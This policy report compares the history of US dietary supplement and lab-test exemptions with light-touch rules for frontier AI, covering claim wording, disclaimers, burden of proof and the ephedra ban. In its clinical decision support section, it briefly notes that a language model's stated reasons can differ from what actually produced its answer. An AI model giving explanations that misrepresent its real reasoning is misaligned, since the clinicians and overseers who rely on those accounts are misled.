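# What the history of dietary supplement and lab test regulation predicts for light-touch AI rules

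## How the two exemptions work, and which AI rules count as light-touch

In the United States, a company must prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine is safe and effective before anyone may buy it. Two kinds of health product have reached the public for decades without such a check. Congress exempted dietary supplements, such as vitamin tablets and herbal capsules, in a 1994 law. The FDA itself exempted most laboratory-developed tests (LDTs), which a single laboratory designs, makes and runs, by choosing for nearly fifty years not to apply its requirements to them. American rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now similar. For the most part, a company may release its product first, and the government relies on the company's disclosures and promises or acts after something goes wrong. The AI rules have not been in place long enough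 to show their effects, but the two older exemptions have.

### Drugs, devices and foods

The FDA's authority comes mainly from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, under which a product's category determines how much its maker has to prove, and when. The category depends largely on intended use, the purpose the seller states or implies. A product is a drug if the seller offers it to treat or prevent disease or, unless it is a food, to affect the structure or function of the body.

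Drugs face the heaviest demands. As Wang (2002) describes in *Dietary Supplements*, a history of the supplement rules, a drug's maker must support its claims with "adequate and well-controlled investigations" and cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it. Because the drug stays off the market while evidence is missing, the maker has a strong reason to produce that evidence.

Medical devices came under a comparable system in 1976, when Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments and had the FDA sort devices by risk. Makers of the simplest devices mostly have general duties, such as registering with the agency and listing their products. A moderate-risk device usually needs clearance, which requires its maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Only the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, need full approval based on evidence about the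 device itself. The test kits that manufacturers sell to hospitals and laboratories are also devices.

A food company, by contrast, can sell a new soup without permission. The FDA can act against unsafe or mislabeled food, but it generally has to find the problem first. The main exception is a new food additive, which the maker must show in advance is safe unless the additive qualifies for an exemption. Food companies may also mention effects on the body's structure or function without the food being regulated as a drug, since all food has such effects.

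### How supplements and laboratory tests came to escape review

Before 1994 supplements fit poorly into these categories. Courts let a supplement count as a food only if its claims concerned food uses such as taste, aroma or nutrition, so sellers of St. John's wort, an herb with a history of use against depression, could not mention mood. In 1973 the FDA tried to regulate high-dose vitamins as drugs. A federal court ruled that a high dose alone did not make a vitamin a drug, and Congress wrote that limit on the FDA into law in 1976 with the Proxmire Amendment. According to Wang, the agency then mostly reacted to safety problems and explicit drug claims.

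The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 (DSHEA) went much further, creating a broad category of products with its own rules. The category covers vitamins, minerals, herbs, amino acids, other dietary substances and extracts of any of these. Sellers can make structure/function claims, such as "promotes regularity", without approval if they have some evidence and print a notice that the FDA has not evaluated the claim. The seller of a new dietary ingredient, meaning one not marketed in the United States before 15 October 1994, must in most cases notify the FDA and give evidence that the ingredient can "reasonably be expected to be safe", but does not need approval. DSHEA also moved the burden of proof on safety to the FDA, which must generally show that a supplement poses a significant or unreasonable risk before taking it off the market. *Bolstering Supplement Regulations*,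 in The Regulatory Review, attributes to this burden the ten years between the FDA's first warning about ephedra, a weight-loss ingredient, and its ban in 2004.

When Congress passed the device law in 1976, a typical laboratory-developed test (LDT) came from one hospital laboratory, whose specialists ran it by hand in small numbers, and the FDA left such tests alone. It later called this policy enforcement discretion, meaning that an agency chooses not to apply requirements it says it has the power to apply. *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, Papagiannopoulos's chapter on the court case that ended the FDA's latest attempt at oversight, describes how laboratories came to run complex genetic tests at scale and market them nationwide. Some also labeled tests as LDTs even though no single laboratory had designed, made and used them. By 2024, the FDA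 estimated that about 1,200 laboratories offered about 79,000 LDTs.

Both products are still regulated. Supplement sellers must label their products truthfully. CMS, the Medicare agency, regulates laboratories under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which require certification, qualified directors, regular proficiency testing and inspections. The FDA argued for adding its own review because CLIA covers how well a laboratory performs a test, while device law covers the test's design. This roughly matches the difference between analytical validity, which is whether a test measures its target correctly, and clinical validity, which is whether the result correctly indicates the patient's condition. A laboratory can measure a protein perfectly and still sell a worthless test if the protein has nothing to do with the disease.

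The table sets out both histories. Wang is the source for most of the early supplement dates and Papagiannopoulos for those on tests.

| Date | Product | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Supplements | Congress passes the Proxmire Amendment, which stops the FDA from treating a vitamin as a drug merely because of its dose |
| 1976 | Tests | Congress passes the Medical Device Amendments; the FDA does not apply them to most laboratory-made tests |
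| 1988 | Tests | Congress passes CLIA, with federal quality standards for laboratories |
| 1990 | Supplements | Congress allows FDA-approved health claims on foods; the FDA later holds supplements to the same standard of evidence |
| 1992 | Tests | The FDA asserts authority over laboratory-made tests in a draft guide, which it never finalizes |
| 1993 | Supplements | An FDA task force recommends regulating amino acids as drugs, after reports linking 38 deaths to one of them, L-tryptophan |
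| October 1994 | Supplements | DSHEA becomes law |
| 1997 | Tests | The FDA regulates some ingredients of laboratory-made tests and continues to leave most of the tests alone |
| 2004 | Supplements | The FDA bans ephedra |
| 2006 | Supplements | Congress requires companies to report serious adverse events to the FDA |
| 2010 | Tests | The FDA announces that it is reconsidering its enforcement discretion |
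| 2014 | Tests | The FDA proposes to phase in regulation over nine years |
| 2016 | Tests | The House Appropriations Committee directs the FDA to suspend that work |
| 2020 | Tests | Lawyers at the FDA's parent department question whether the agency has the authority at all |
| May 2024 | Tests | The FDA issues a final rule that treats the tests as devices |
| March 2025 | Tests | A federal judge in Texas sets the rule aside; the government does not appeal |
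| September 2025 | Tests | The FDA formally rescinds the rule |
| December 2026 | Both | Neither product generally needs FDA approval before sale |

### Three legal forms

Dietary supplements and lab tests avoided review under different legal arrangements, and AI companies mostly rely on a third. The practical difference is who can end each arrangement.

A regulator cannot override an exemption written into statute. The FDA cannot demand clinical trials for a lawfully sold supplement, however worried its staff are, and a new president or commissioner cannot change that. Congress would have to pass another law.

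Under enforcement discretion, the agency maintains that its requirements apply but declines to enforce them. In the 1990s the FDA assured laboratories that it did "not intend to routinely exercise its authority" over their tests, which implied that it could start at any time. When it tried to do so with a 2024 rule, a judge set the rule aside, holding that the device law covers physical products and has never applied to laboratory services. The FDA's long restraint also counted against it, because the judge found it implausible that a whole sector had been breaking the law for nearly fifty years with only that restraint to protect it. No higher court has ruled on the question, but for now the exemption rests on a reading of the statute, and restoring FDA review would probably take an act of Congress. In effect, this puts the tests closer to the position of supplements.

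No statute backs a voluntary agreement, so a company can break one without breaking the law, but it gets no legal protection in return. Since 2024 several AI companies have agreed to let a center in the Commerce Department test their models. The Next Web notes that these agreements are not contracts, that the companies can withdraw at any time and that no statute requires evaluation before release. A supplement maker can cite DSHEA in court if the FDA demands too much, but an AI company that cooperates with a voluntary review has no comparable law to cite if the government later asks for more.

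### Which AI rules are light-touch

In this report, light-touch rules are those that let a product reach the market without government approval and rely on disclosure, voluntary commitments or action after harm. By that definition, the FDA's approach to both supplements and laboratory-developed tests is light-touch.

The AI rules compared here apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary federal review in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Six companies have also signed an accord with the White House and are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says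 AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary. Some states, starting with California, require developers to disclose how they manage serious risks. Three bills are before Congress, and none had become law as of early December 2026. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. These bills parallel the attempts to bring supplements and lab tests back under review.

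The federal review is clearly light-touch on paper, though whether it deserves the label is open to dispute. Section 3(c) of the order rules out reading it as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, read this clause as ending the idea of an "FDA for AI", but pointed out that the order also sets up the government benchmark that a mandatory system would need.

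Practice has looked different. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which made them unavailable to the public. Two weeks later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. The Center for American Progress argues from these events, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the review is voluntary in name only. Although the Center is a liberal think tank and a critic of the administration, the events are public, and other observers read them similarly. Hashim and colleagues describe the licensing in the MONITOR Act as in effect a formal version of what the administration already does. Axios wrote in its *AI+ Government* newsletter in June that a light-touch vision had given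 way to case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

Outsiders have trouble settling the matter because the terms are secret. In August, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that the threshold for covered models was classified and that the White House would not disclose the finished framework's contents. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner also wrote the Center's analysis.

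The federal review therefore looks light-touch in law but stricter in practice, at least for the companies that the administration watches most closely. DSHEA left the FDA with too little power to act early, whereas one open question about the federal AI review is whether the government has too much power with too few rules. The accord and the state disclosure laws are more similar to the health exemptions than the federal review is.

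### What two cases can show

Supplements and laboratory-developed tests attract attention because oversight of them stayed weak for so long, so they are a poor guide to how often weak oversight lasts. If, hypothetically, Congress and the agencies had granted forty exemptions from review since 1976 and ended thirty-eight of them within a few years, the two that remained would look the same as supplements and tests do today. Estimating the true rate would require a list of all the exemptions, including the ones that ended so quickly that nobody writes about them.

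The two cases are also less independent than they seem. The FDA administered both exemptions under the same 1938 act, with oversight from Congress. If something peculiar to the FDA or to American health politics drove both histories, there is no reason to expect the same pattern in AI. But shoppers choose supplements while doctors order most lab tests, and the two exemptions began in different legal forms, so a pattern that appears in both cases deserves somewhat more weight than one that appears in only one.

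Two cases can show how a mechanism works, because the record is long enough to trace what the regulator could not find out, who came to depend on the exemption, and what happened when someone tried to end it. One case can also refute a general claim, such as the argument sometimes made for light-touch rules that a regulator can hold its power in reserve and use it once the need becomes clear. The FDA believed it held such a power over laboratory tests, but when it tried to use the power, it no longer had it. This does not make the same outcome likely for AI, but it does mean that nobody can take the reserve power for granted.

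## How the wording of a claim decides whether a product is reviewed

The FDA often decides whether to review a product based on its intended use, which it usually judges from the label and advertising. A company can therefore sometimes avoid premarket review, a government check of the evidence before sale, by rewording its claims. Supplement sellers have relied on this since 1994, and regulators in the United States and the European Union (EU) now classify much AI software in a similar way.

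### Structure/function claims and disease claims

DSHEA allows structure/function claims without approval, but they may describe only support for a normal function of the body. A claim that a product treats, prevents or cures a disease, known as a disease claim, needs FDA authorization. A seller may write "support immunity" but not "boost the immune system against colds and flu", because colds and flu are diseases.

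A seller who makes a structure/function claim has three duties, which the FDA's *Small Entity Compliance Guide on Structure/Function Claims* (2002) explains for small companies. Before making the claim, the seller must have substantiation, meaning evidence that the claim is truthful and not misleading. The seller must notify the FDA within 30 days after first selling the product with the claim. The seller must also print a disclaimer saying that the FDA has not evaluated the statement and that the product is not intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease.

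These duties do little to help the FDA check whether a claim is true. The company keeps the substantiation in its own files, and the agency cannot compel it to hand them over. If a dispute reaches court, the FDA has to prove that the claim is false or misleading. The notice can arrive a month after sales begin, and FDA staff read it mainly to check that the company has not made a disease claim.

In January 2000 the FDA issued a rule for telling the two kinds of claim apart. It defined a disease as damage to an organ or body system that stops it from working properly, or a state of health that leads to such damage, like high blood pressure. It also listed ten criteria for spotting a disease claim. Some are obvious, such as naming a disease or offering the product as a substitute for a drug. Others cover implied claims, such as the product name "CarpalHealth", and a heart symbol on the label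 usually counts as one too. The FDA accepts "supports the immune system" because the immune system does more than fight disease, but it treats "supports the body's antiviral capabilities" as a disease claim.

The FDA conceded that a clear line may not always be possible. When a condition is linked to a natural process such as aging, the agency counts it as a disease if fewer than half of the people going through the process have it, or if it can cause significant or permanent harm without effective treatment. Sellers may therefore mention mild memory loss associated with aging but not senile dementia.

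### One capsule, two labels

If a company labels its garlic extract capsules "lowers cholesterol", it is making a disease claim, because the FDA regards high cholesterol as so closely tied to heart disease and stroke that any promise to reduce it implies treatment. If the label on the same capsules reads "helps maintain cholesterol levels that are already in the normal range", the company is making a structure/function claim.

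| | "Helps maintain cholesterol levels that are already in the normal range" | "Lowers cholesterol" |
|---|---|---|
| Legal category | Dietary supplement | Unapproved drug |
| Evidence | The seller keeps it on file | The seller must satisfy the FDA before sale |
| Contact with the FDA | A notice within 30 days after sales begin | An application before sales begin |
| Disclaimer | Mandatory | Does not make the claim lawful |
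| The FDA's options | Prove that the claim is false or misleading | Send a warning letter, seize the product, or seek an injunction or prosecution |

The common phrase "supports healthy cholesterol" falls between these two labels. The FDA requires a seller to make "absolutely clear" that the claim concerns levels that are already normal, but "healthy cholesterol" could describe either the levels a customer has or the ones they want. A cautious lawyer would add the longer wording. The industry knows these distinctions well. *Understanding Dietary Supplement Claims* (2021), from the trade group Consumer Healthcare Products Association, lists "mood support" as acceptable and "helps ease depression" as not.

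The capsules carry the same risks under either label, and a shopper with high cholesterol might buy them with either. The rule also affects what evidence is worth collecting. Even if a good trial showed that the company's garlic lowers cholesterol in patients, the company could not put the result on the label without going through the FDA. The milder claim costs less to support, and the company can make it immediately.

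Moving the bolder claim from the bottle to a television commercial would not solve the company's problem, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair or deceptive business practices, treats a health advertisement without adequate support as deceptive. The FTC can also demand a company's evidence, which the FDA cannot. The FTC's older advertising guide for the supplement industry describes a long-standing agreement under which the FDA takes the lead on supplement labels and the FTC takes the lead on advertising.

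### What sellers did with the rules

In 2012 the inspector general of the FDA's parent department published the most detailed official study of how these duties work. The staff bought 127 supplements for weight loss or immune support, about half in shops in five cities and the rest online, and found 378 structure/function claims on them. They asked manufacturers for the evidence behind 119 of the products and received 1,624 documents covering 72 of them.

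Only 557 of those documents were studies in humans, and none of these studies met all of the FDA's recommendations for competent and reliable evidence. Only 2 percent tested the actual product. About a third concerned diseases, which supplement sellers may not claim to treat. One company submitted a thirty-year-old handwritten college term paper.

The other two requirements worked little better. FDA staff could find notices for only 21 of the 127 supplements, because they stored the notices as scans they couldn't search by product or company name. Nine products lacked the disclaimer. Another 26, or 20 percent, carried prohibited disease claims, including some about HIV.

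The inspector general recommended that the FDA ask Congress for power to review substantiation, and the FDA said only that it would consider the idea. *Structure/Function Claims Fail to Meet Federal Requirements* (Nutraceuticals World, 2012) reports the Natural Products Association's objection that the sample covered 127 of an estimated 29,000 products. The objection is fair to the percentages, because the sample was not random (no complete list of supplements existed), and the staff did not judge whether the claims were true. But companies chose whether to send evidence, and a company with strong studies had good reason to send them. The failure to find the notices was also a failure of the FDA's own filing, regardless of the sample.

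Most fish oil labels that make a health claim use wording the FDA has not reviewed, though large trials have found no cardiovascular benefit at the doses typical of supplements. *Health Claims and Doses of Fish Oil Supplements in the US* (Assadourian, Peterson and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,819 fish oil labels in a federal database and found at least one health claim on 2,082 of them, or 74 percent. Of those, 399 used wording that the FDA had reviewed, and the other 1,683 made only structure/function claims such as "promotes heart health".

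Shoppers appear to read phrases like "supports heart health" as promises about disease. In *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements* (2025), Assadourian, Peterson and Navar showed each of 2,239 American adults one of four fish oil labels that differed only in the claim. Without any claim, 53.9 percent thought the product would probably reduce the risk of a heart attack. The figure was 62.5 percent with "supports heart health," which the FDA does not review, and 60.3 percent with a reviewed claim about heart disease, which the FDA allows only with a qualification about the limits of the research.

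The increase was modest because most people already had opinions about fish oil. A second survey of 2,164 adults therefore used an invented supplement, Viadin H. About 40 percent of those who saw a heart-related label expected it to prevent heart attacks, compared with about 20 percent of those who saw a brain-related label. Some respondents also expected Viadin H to prevent cancer, so part of the sample was probably clicking at random. The comparison between labels still holds because they were assigned at random, though the survey did not test whether they changed what anyone bought. The result undermines the 2000 rule's assumption that "supports heart health" and "prevents heart attacks" mean different things to a shopper.

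### Whether the disclaimer helps

The disclaimer is supposed to correct that impression. According to the Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact*, a *Health Affairs* review of 11 studies found that consumers mostly did not notice the disclaimer or did not change their minds because of it. In randomized tests, people thought much the same of a product with or without it, and many who had read it still believed that the FDA had evaluated the product. The trade publication MM+M reported that, according to the same review, many consumers dismissed the disclaimer as legal protection for the company.

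Part of the trouble is that many people misunderstand the law. In the largest survey in that review, of 3,500 adults, almost half thought that the government must approve weight-loss supplements and herbal products for effectiveness before sale. A survey of active-duty American soldiers, *Confidence in the efficacy and safety of dietary supplements*, found that only 3.8 percent believed that the government requires supplements to work, although 30.3 percent believed that it requires them to be safe. The questions and samples differed, so the surveys do not give a single rate of misunderstanding.

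A fuller explanation may influence consumers when one line of small print does not. In one experiment, people given a short lesson on DSHEA rated supplements as less safe and less effective than people without the lesson did. Green and Armstrong's *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* (2012) found no evidence that government-mandated disclaimers in advertising generally benefit consumers. The paper also makes an argument about free speech, so it is better read as a case against mandates than as a neutral survey.

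The FDA has recently relaxed the disclaimer duty. In its *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025), the agency stopped enforcing a rule that the disclaimer appear on every label panel that carries a claim, and admitted that it had "rarely, if ever" enforced it. In practice, one full disclaimer, linked to each claim by an asterisk, is now enough. Private lawyers had been more active than the FDA in using the rule. In *CRN Applauds FDA Clarification on DSHEA Disclaimer After Years of Industry Advocacy* (2025), the Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade association, complained of a recent rise in class actions based on it. In May 2026 the Council asked the FDA to write the change into its regulations and to declare that the change blocks such lawsuits, including those over past labels.

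### Wellness apps and clinical software

The closest AI counterpart is health software, which the FDA also sorts by intended use. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, with no link to disease, is not legally a medical device. The table in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* shows that the FDA uses enforcement discretion for software that links a healthy lifestyle to a lower risk of certain chronic diseases, meaning it chooses not to enforce device requirements. Both policies apply only to low-risk products. For example, an app that encourages walking is not a device, and the FDA does not step in if its maker adds that walking may help reduce the risk of diabetes. The FDA can require review if the maker offers the app to detect diabetes.

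The FDA revised its general wellness policy on 6 January 2026, along with its policy on clinical decision support, which is software that helps health professionals choose a diagnosis or treatment. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revisions as a way to promote AI innovation. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that neither document specifically mentions AI and that the agency did not invite public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. On 7 January, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). At an online meeting on 11 February, FDA staff stressed that the key principles of the wellness policy had not changed (Honigman, *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*).

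Lawyers advise companies on the wellness revision much as they do on the supplement rules. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises companies to check that their claims, labels and marketing focus on general wellness, not specific diseases. An article in the National Law Review extends the advice to dashboards, notifications and support messages, since the FDA may look at all of them.

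The policy on clinical decision support depends on a four-part test in the statute. Broadly, the software must not analyze medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support a health professional's decision, and must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. In 2022 the FDA took the view that software offering a single recommendation, instead of several options, fails the part about supporting a decision. The agency still holds that view, but it now declines to enforce the device rules when only one recommendation is "clinically appropriate". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define that phrase.

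One of the FDA's examples is a program that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, for the radiologist to revise. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* presents this as an opening for large language models, since the agency considers what a tool is for, not how it works. That approach may suit older software better. A language model can give reasons for its recommendation, but researchers have repeatedly found that such reasons can differ from what produced the answer. A doctor who reviews them may therefore not see the real basis for the recommendation.

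The FDA could have read the statute more generously and permanently exempted these tools from its oversight. Gonzalez and Newberger cannot see why it did not, but they note that enforcement discretion lets the agency change its mind. For decades, the FDA believed it could also change its mind about laboratory tests. If hospitals come to depend on the new tools, the agency may find it just as hard to start enforcing its rules on them.

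### Chatbots that answer health questions

General chatbots fit these categories poorly. The exclusion for decision support covers tools for health professionals, so it does not apply to a chatbot that advises patients. The wellness exclusion does not extend to disease, which people often ask chatbots about. In *Digital Health Policy*, the law firm Foley & Lardner describes the January documents as addressing AI "chatbots", although the FDA did not name them.

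Companies rely on how they describe a product to keep it out of the category that needs review. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect medical records and fitness apps, and described it as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The wording closely resembles the supplement disclaimer and has a similar purpose. But the FDA can read a supplement's fixed label in a shop, while a chatbot produces new text in every conversation. If a user describes chest pain and the reply names a likely cause, the user has received something close to a diagnosis that no employee wrote or checked. It remains unsettled how much weight such replies carry as evidence of intended use.

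No law requires chatbots to attach a disclaimer to each medical answer, and most have stopped doing so. *A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found disclaimers in about 26 percent of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and about 1 percent in 2025. The supplement evidence suggests that restoring the disclaimers might not change much, and that regulators should test whether a warning changes what users believe before accepting it in place of review.

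### FTC cases over AI claims

The FTC polices AI advertising under the same law it applies to supplements. In September 2024 it announced a group of cases called Operation AI Comply. One target was DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the agency acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found it 53 percent accurate. In both cases the agency compared an advertisement with the evidence behind it, which required no special AI statute and no ruling on how the technology worked.

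A third case from 2024 turned out differently. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could generate detailed customer reviews, and the FTC objected that users could flood the internet with fake ones. The complaint was about what customers could do with the tool, and two of the five commissioners dissented. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, citing the administration's AI policy and flaws in the original complaint. One reversal after a change of administration proves little, but it suggests that cases about false claims are on firmer legal ground than cases about capabilities.

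### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses intended purpose in its main classification of systems, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, promotional material and technical documents. A system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes screening job applicants and deciding on public benefits, or if it is part of a product, such as many medical devices, that already needs an independent check. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. For most uses on the list, providers assess their own compliance.

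A provider can also conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. Systems that profile individuals cannot be exempted this way. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, but does not need an authority's approval before selling it. This resembles supplement makers' duty to substantiate their claims, except that European authorities can demand the documents.

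The Act originally applied the high-risk duties to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. It also proposed dropping the registration duty for providers that exempt themselves. Authorities would then be unable to find out which products make which claims, as the FDA was in 2012.

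### Models without a single intended use

A rule based on claims works best when the seller decides what a product is for and most of the danger comes from that use. Frontier developers sell a single model for writing, programming, research and any other use customers find. Nobody advertises a model's ability to help a criminal break into a computer network, and the developer may not know how good the model is at this until someone tests it. Rules on claims also protect buyers from being misled, but the harm from a break-in falls on the network's owner and doesn't depend on anyone being misled.

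European legislators accepted much of this argument. The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, whatever their providers say they are for. It sets heavier duties for the most capable models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is one of them. A company that uses a general chatbot to screen job applicants takes on the duties of a high-risk provider, because it has given the system a new purpose. California's 2025 law on frontier developers also uses computing power as its threshold.

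Even the supplement rules do not depend entirely on claims. Under the 2000 rule, a seller who lists aspirin as an ingredient makes an implied disease claim, whatever else the label says, because people know what aspirin treats. The duty to notify the FDA about a new dietary ingredient depends on the ingredient's history. Congress and the FDA evidently thought that some contents matter regardless of the wording. Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities would similarly focus on what the model can do, whatever its developer claims.

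Defenders of claims-based rules can reply that claims remain the easiest thing to police, because they are public and an official can check them without access to the product's inner workings. The inspector general's staff found prohibited disease claims on 26 supplements by reading the labels. They did not judge whether the evidence for the permitted claims was adequate, because that would have taken a full scientific review. Many AI products also have a definite purpose, such as giving legal advice or drafting radiology reports, even when they run on a general-purpose model. A regulator can check whether those products perform as promised, as the FTC did with Workado.

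That reply is persuasive for specialized products, but easy detection has not led companies to comply. One in five of the supplements the inspector general examined carried a claim that anyone who had read the rule could have spotted. In Britain, where the rules are different, the Advertising Standards Authority found that advertisements for supplements and wellness products often breach them (Nicolle, 2026, *Thousands of supplement ads at risk of non-compliance, ASA investigation finds*). Easy detection helps only if an agency has the staff and the will to follow up.

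For frontier models, safety claims may be the most important to police. California's law forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. The state can enforce this without deciding what a model is for. Developers can reduce their legal risk by making fewer or vaguer promises, much as supplement sellers learned to write "supports" instead of "lowers".

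## Who has to prove danger: the supplement law and the ephedra ban

If a supplement's label makes only permitted claims, its seller has little else to prove, because the FDA has the burden of showing that the product is dangerous. The agency needed about ten years to meet that burden for ephedra, a plant stimulant.

### The government's burden

Under food law, nobody may sell an adulterated product. DSHEA gives four safety grounds on which a supplement counts as adulterated.

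| Ground | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| Significant or unreasonable risk | The product or an ingredient presents such a risk of illness or injury when people use it as the label directs, or in the ordinary way if the label gives no directions |
| Inadequate information on a new ingredient | Too little is known for "reasonable assurance" that the ingredient does not present such a risk |
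| Imminent hazard | The Secretary of Health and Human Services, who oversees the FDA, has personally declared one; the Secretary must then promptly open a hearing to confirm or withdraw the declaration |
| Poisonous or harmful substance | The supplement contains a substance that makes it injurious under the older food-safety test, at the labeled dose |

In court, the United States bears the burden of proof "on each element", and the judge decides the issue without deferring to the FDA. Before the FDA refers a case on the first ground for a civil suit, it must give the company notice and a chance to respond.

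Suppose the FDA learns that thirty people had strokes while taking a pill with a recommended dose of two capsules a day. To win a case against the company, it needs evidence that the pill raises the risk of stroke at roughly that dose, and that the strokes were not due to age, high blood pressure or chance. The company can answer that the thirty people took more than the recommended dose. The company has no duty to run a trial, and if nobody else runs one, the FDA may have little evidence beyond the injury reports. A drug company would have had to finish its trials before selling the pill.

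Congress did not define "significant or unreasonable risk," and the two adjectives need not mean the same thing. A small risk might still be unreasonable if the product does the user no good. The FDA eventually based its case against ephedra on that reading.

The law is most lenient toward ingredients that companies sold in the United States before 15 October 1994. Sachs (2005), in *Ephedra and the Failure of Dietary Supplement Regulation*, describes the effect as a presumption of safety. The presumption comes from the burden of proof, since a seller of an old ingredient does not have to give the FDA notice or safety data before sale. An ingredient qualifies because somebody marketed it before the cutoff, regardless of whether there is evidence that it is safe. The government never drew up an official list of qualifying ingredients, and the FDA does not accept trade associations' lists as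 proof that an ingredient qualifies.

### What a notice for a new ingredient does

The seller of an ingredient that reached the American market later must have a basis for expecting it to be safe. The seller must also send the FDA that basis, including any published studies, at least 75 days before sale, unless the ingredient was already in the food supply in a chemically unaltered form.

The FDA can then reply that it has no objection, that the notice is incomplete, that the evidence falls short, or that the substance does not qualify as a dietary ingredient. It can also choose not to reply. Neither a reply nor silence counts as approval, and an objection does not by itself prohibit the sale. The company can start selling after 75 days. If it ignores an objection, the FDA would still have to go to court or use another enforcement power, but its case would be easier to make, because on the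 second ground in the table it has to show only that the safety information is inadequate. After 90 days the notice becomes public, except for trade secrets.

Skipping the notice is a violation, but before the FDA can act on it, the agency must discover the product and deal with the seller's likely reply that the ingredient was on sale before 1994. In 2016 the FDA said it had received fewer than 1,000 notices since DSHEA became law, and it estimated that more than 5,500 new supplements reached the market every year. Most new products probably use old ingredients, so the difference does not measure how many companies broke the rule, and the FDA had no way to measure that.

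### Ephedra, 1993 to 2003

Chinese medicine has used ephedra, or ma huang, for thousands of years to treat colds and asthma. Its main active chemical, ephedrine, raises blood pressure and heart rate. American companies sold ephedra for energy and weight loss, often with a source of caffeine.

According to Sachs, the FDA banned drugs combining ephedrine with caffeine in 1983, citing health concerns and the use of such pills to imitate illegal drugs. Because ephedra is a plant, the same two stimulants became lawful again when sold as a supplement rather than a drug, though Sachs describes their effects in the body as the same.

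Between December 1993 and September 1995, the Texas health department received about 500 reports of adverse events in people who had taken supplements containing ephedrine and related chemicals. Eight of the people had died, most of them from heart attacks or strokes. In 1995 and 1996, the FDA issued warnings and consulted outside advisers, many of whom favored taking the products off the market.

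In June 1997, when the FDA had more than 800 injury reports, it proposed a milder rule. Each serving would have to contain less than 8 milligrams of ephedrine and related chemicals, and labels would tell users to take less than 24 milligrams a day and to stop after seven days. The rule would also prohibit combining ephedra with caffeine or other stimulants. The seven-day limit would have ended ephedra's use for weight loss, which takes longer than a week.

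Two years later the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the proposal. The auditors agreed that the reports justified concern, but found that the FDA had based its dose limit on only 13 of them and had not established that ephedra caused the injuries. They advised the agency to gather more evidence before issuing a final rule. In April 2000 the FDA withdrew the limits on dose and duration.

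The criticism was scientifically fair, because voluntary reports are often incomplete and a stroke in someone who takes diet pills may have another cause. But no one had to produce the evidence the auditors wanted. Later in 2000, the toxicologists Christine Haller and Neal Benowitz published a closer review of 140 reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They judged that ephedra had definitely or probably caused 31 percent of the events and possibly caused another 31 percent.

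Metabolife, which sold a leading ephedra product called Metabolife 356, had the best collection of complaints. In 1998 it told the FDA that it knew of no serious harm to a customer. In August 2002, while the Justice Department was investigating that statement, the company handed over thousands of records of calls to its health line. The GAO counted 14,684 complaints, including 18 reports of heart attacks, 26 of strokes, 43 of seizures and 5 of deaths. Many of the records were only a few scribbled words, so they were no better than the FDA's own reports at proving cause. But they showed that a company could have thousands of complaints while the agency worked from a few hundred cases. No law then required supplement sellers to report such complaints, but lying to the FDA was a crime, and Metabolife's founder later pleaded guilty to it. In 2006 Congress required supplement companies to report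 serious events.

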